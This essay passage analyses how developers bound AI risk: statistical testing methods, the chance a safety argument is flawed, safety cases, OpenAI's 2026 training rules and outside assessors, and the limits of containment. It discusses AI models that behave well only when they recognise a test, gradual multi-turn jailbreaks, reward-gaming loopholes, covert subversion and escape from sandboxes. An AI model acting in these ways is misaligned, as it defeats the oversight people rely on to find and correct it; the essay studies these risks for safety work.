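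Suppose an AI would do harm in one task in 100, but behaves well whenever it recognises a test, which it does 999 times in 1,000. It then fails about one test in 100,000. A tester who runs 30,000 tests has about a 74 per cent chance of seeing no failures. A tester who saw none would conclude that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000, although the real rate is a hundred times higher.

OpenAI has suggested that developers track whether models recognise tests and set thresholds that block further progress, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Such a threshold is useful if developers can measure recognition reliably. They can easily catch a model that mentions the test in its written reasoning, but a model that recognises the test without mentioning it may stay below the threshold.

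### Statistical bounds on language models

Researchers have recently developed methods that put rigorous bounds on how often a language model breaks a rule. Moon and Varshney describe three such methods, BEAVER, C3LLM and Lumos, each of which bounds something different.

BEAVER (Suresh and colleagues, 2025) calculates a guaranteed range for the probability that a model's output obeys a rule, such as containing no personal data or no insecure code. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, so a program can add up the probabilities of whole outputs without relying on a random sample. The method only works for rules that, once broken, stay broken whatever text follows. Suppose the program finds that outputs with 90 per cent of the total probability contain no personal data and that 2 per cent contain someone's address, and has not yet examined the other 8 per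 cent. The chance of a leak is then between 2 and 10 per cent. More computing narrows the range, but to prove that the chance of a leak is below one in a billion, the program could leave at most a billionth of the probability unexamined.

Some failures appear only after several exchanges. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that Anthropic warned in November 2026 against relying on single-prompt tests. A model might refuse a harmful request at first, then comply after the user gradually changes the context. C3LLM (Wang and colleagues, 2026) bounds this risk by sampling whole conversations. It uses the Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact form of the reasoning behind 3/n that also works when some trials fail. If 20 of 1,000 sampled conversations are harmful, the 95 per cent interval for the true rate runs from about 1.2 to 3.1 per cent.

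Lumos (Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026) is a programming language for describing how to generate test prompts, including driving scenes for models that interpret images. Statistical methods then bound the failure rate over those prompts. The main advantage of Lumos is that the tester has to state exactly which inputs the bound covers.

A bound over a chosen set of prompts gives little assurance against someone who searches for the worst prompt. If one prompt in a billion makes a model explain how to build a weapon, random testing will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time.

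Moon and Varshney rank guarantees by how many situations they cover. Testing covers the inputs someone tried, a statistical bound covers a chosen distribution of inputs, and a proof like theirs covers every action the AI could choose. But a guarantee with wider coverage isn't necessarily more important. A bound on how often a model gives dangerous advice may be worth more than a proof that it reads only certain files.

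### What theory added to bridges

Civil engineers learned to make safe structures without testing each design millions of times. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. They credit deeper theoretical understanding with reducing the rate to less than 0.4 per cent per decade, though better steel and regular inspections also helped.

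Without any theory, a builder who wanted 95 per cent confidence in that lower rate would have to put up 750 bridges of one design and watch them all stand for ten years, then repeat this for the next design. An engineer with a theory of loads and materials can calculate whether a new bridge will stand before anyone crosses it. The theory also lets her test one steel bar and apply the result to a whole bridge. A theory of how neural networks behave on new inputs might similarly let developers apply AI test results to untested situations, and Dalrymple and colleagues suggest this as one way to strengthen the tests.

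But engineers developed their theory partly by studying collapses, and it still had gaps. In November 1940, wind destroyed the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State four months after it opened. The designers had allowed for steady wind pressure, but not for the way wind could make such a narrow, flexible deck twist until it broke.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg considered arguments that a disaster is extremely unlikely, such as those that a particle collider won't destroy the Earth. They pointed out that the total risk includes the chance that the argument itself is flawed:

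P(harm) = P(harm, if the argument is correct) × P(argument correct) + P(harm, if the argument is flawed) × P(argument flawed)

Suppose builders have a proof that their system does harm with a probability of one in a billion. The argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a serious flaw, and if it does, the chance of harm is one in ten. The total is:

0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.1 × 0.001 ≈ 0.0001

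The risk is about 1 in 10,000, a hundred thousand times the proved figure, and almost all of it comes from the possible flaw.

| What the builders improve | Total risk |
|---|---|
| Nothing | About 1 in 10,000 |
| The proved risk, to one in a trillion | Still about 1 in 10,000 |
| The chance of a flaw, to 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 100,000 |
| The chance of harm if there is a flaw, to 1 in 100 | About 1 in 100,000 |

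The builders would have to reduce the chance of a flaw in the argument to 1 in 100 million just to bring the total risk down to two in a billion. The calculation with a world model that is wrong at a known rate doesn't cover such flaws, because that error rate is already part of the argument. The formula adds the risk from mistakes that nobody has allowed for.

Ord and his colleagues distinguish mistakes in the theory, the model and the calculation. In Ana's greenhouse, these could be a false law of cooling, a model that leaves out hail and an arithmetic error. A proof checker makes mistakes in the calculation very unlikely but does nothing about the other two kinds.

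The two probabilities for a flawed argument are guesses, so the result is also a guess. One in a thousand looks optimistic, given the bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found in verified systems and the weak specifications in Bursuc and colleagues' sample. An argument about a superintelligence would also need a world model and a definition of harm.

The chance that a mistake leads to harm may also be higher for an AI. An error in a proof about a collider doesn't make the collider more dangerous, but an AI that searches for unusual plans may find and exploit an error in its safety analysis. For a hostile superintelligence, the chance of harm after a mistake could therefore be close to one.

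A second argument can reduce the risk, but like a second layer of containment, it helps much less if both can fail for the same reason. For example, if two proofs use the same specification, a mistake in it undermines both.

### What a safety case contains

No single test or proof is enough, so engineers combine their evidence in a structured argument called a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. Britain began to require them for offshore oil platforms after a fire on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988.

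A safety case makes a claim, gives an argument for it, supports each step with evidence and then faces a challenge from someone who tries to refute it. For Ana's spending limit, it might look like this:

| Part | Ana's safety case |
|---|---|
| Claim | The agent never sends more than £100 of Ana's money in a day |
| Argument | The layer refuses anything above the limit, and the agent has no other way to pay |
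| Evidence | A machine-checked proof about the layer, and a search of the agent's computer for saved cards and bank passwords |
| Challenge | A friend looks for gaps in the argument and tries to make the agent pay by another route |

The proof supports only half of the argument, so the search for other ways to pay matters just as much.

People can easily neglect to challenge a safety case. In 2006, a British military aircraft called a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died, although it had a recent safety case. An official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people responsible for the case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, looked for evidence to support that conclusion, and missed the danger of fuel reaching a hot pipe.

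Anthropic has sketched how safety cases for AI might be structured. It thinks a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety is probably infeasible, and wants a clear argument that others can check, ideally one that sets an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. It expects a full case could easily run to hundreds of pages. Ord and his colleagues' formula applies to such a case too, so the limit has to allow for mistakes in the argument.

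### What OpenAI now requires

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* appeared on 28 September 2026, about two months after the break-in at Hugging Face. The company wants structured safety documentation before anyone continues a frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" but concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings unexpected complexity.

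The documentation has to cover the training itself, containment and monitoring. For example, reviewers check training tasks for loopholes that would reward cheating. If nobody responds to an urgent alert in time, the training run pauses automatically. The Indian Express notes that the guidelines don't cover releasing a model or using it within the company.

OpenAI has also added a formal challenge, according to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on a Chinese financial news site. Someone from another team must write a dissent, looking for holes in the case and assessing the risk independently, and the training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can stop the run. If a new discovery, such as a security flaw, could undermine the case, the company must start a plan for pausing every affected run.

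These rules are sensible, and several address failures that contributed to the Hugging Face incident. But the blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced intelligence. One worry is that the method relies on people listing the risks, and a superintelligence might find one they missed. The guidelines also don't clearly count a prevented or abandoned attempt as an incident. An attempt that the sandbox stopped is good evidence about the design, since it shows what the system would have tried without a sandbox.

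By 18 November, OpenAI had begun to use safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, or from internal use to release (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). It said it couldn't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so it depended heavily on sandboxing and monitoring during training. It had cut frontier training off from the live internet and was using its strongest models to search for ways out.

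Outside assessors have begun to examine some of the evidence. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will spend four months testing whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and Transluce will examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. The assessors will have much less access than employees do, and none will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it cannot have a finding removed merely because it is unfavourable. Outsiders will therefore be able to challenge only parts of the case.

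### The case without containment

OpenAI's safety cases assume that containment might work. If nobody could contain a superintelligence, its builders would have only some of the evidence those safety cases use.

| Part of the case | Without containment |
|---|---|
| Sandboxes and network isolation | Lost |
| Monitoring and automatic pauses | May detect harm, but the system could prevent the pause |
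| Good behaviour in tests | Available only for weaker versions or components, and weak if they recognise tests |
| A plan to pause if someone finds a flaw | Works before the first run, but perhaps not afterwards |
| Review of training tasks and rewards | Still useful, but shows what training rewarded and not what the system learned |
| Proofs about the design | Still valid, except those that assume the AI can act only through one layer |
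| Written dissent and individual vetoes | Still useful, because they come before the run |

Apollo will test four claims about OpenAI's models: that training didn't reward subversion, that demanding tests don't provoke it, that the models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Assessors can examine the training rewards before a system runs, but testing the other three claims depends on running it. With an uncontained superintelligence, evidence of attempted subversion might arrive too late to be useful.

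Losing containment also makes a flawed argument more dangerous. In the example with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flawed argument, a box that stops nine escapes in ten would reduce the risk from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000. Without a box, a superintelligence that exploits any flaw would cause harm almost every time the argument is wrong, so the risk would be about 1 in 1,000. Meeting an overall limit of one in a billion would then require an argument with less than a one-in-a-billion chance of a serious flaw. Machine-checked proofs and determined critics can reduce that chance, but nobody could demonstrate such a low figure from the record of past arguments, because by the 3/n rule that would take 3 billion comparable arguments without a serious flaw.

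David Robinson, who oversaw safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's frontier launches, resigned in October 2026 and called for AI laboratories to operate more like nuclear power plants, Asianet Newsable reports. He wants enough layers of protection that one person's mistake can't cause a catastrophe, and argues that "the time for trial and error is over". But the builders of an uncontained superintelligence would have to get their safety case right before the first run, without the chance nuclear operators had to revise theirs after faults and accidents.
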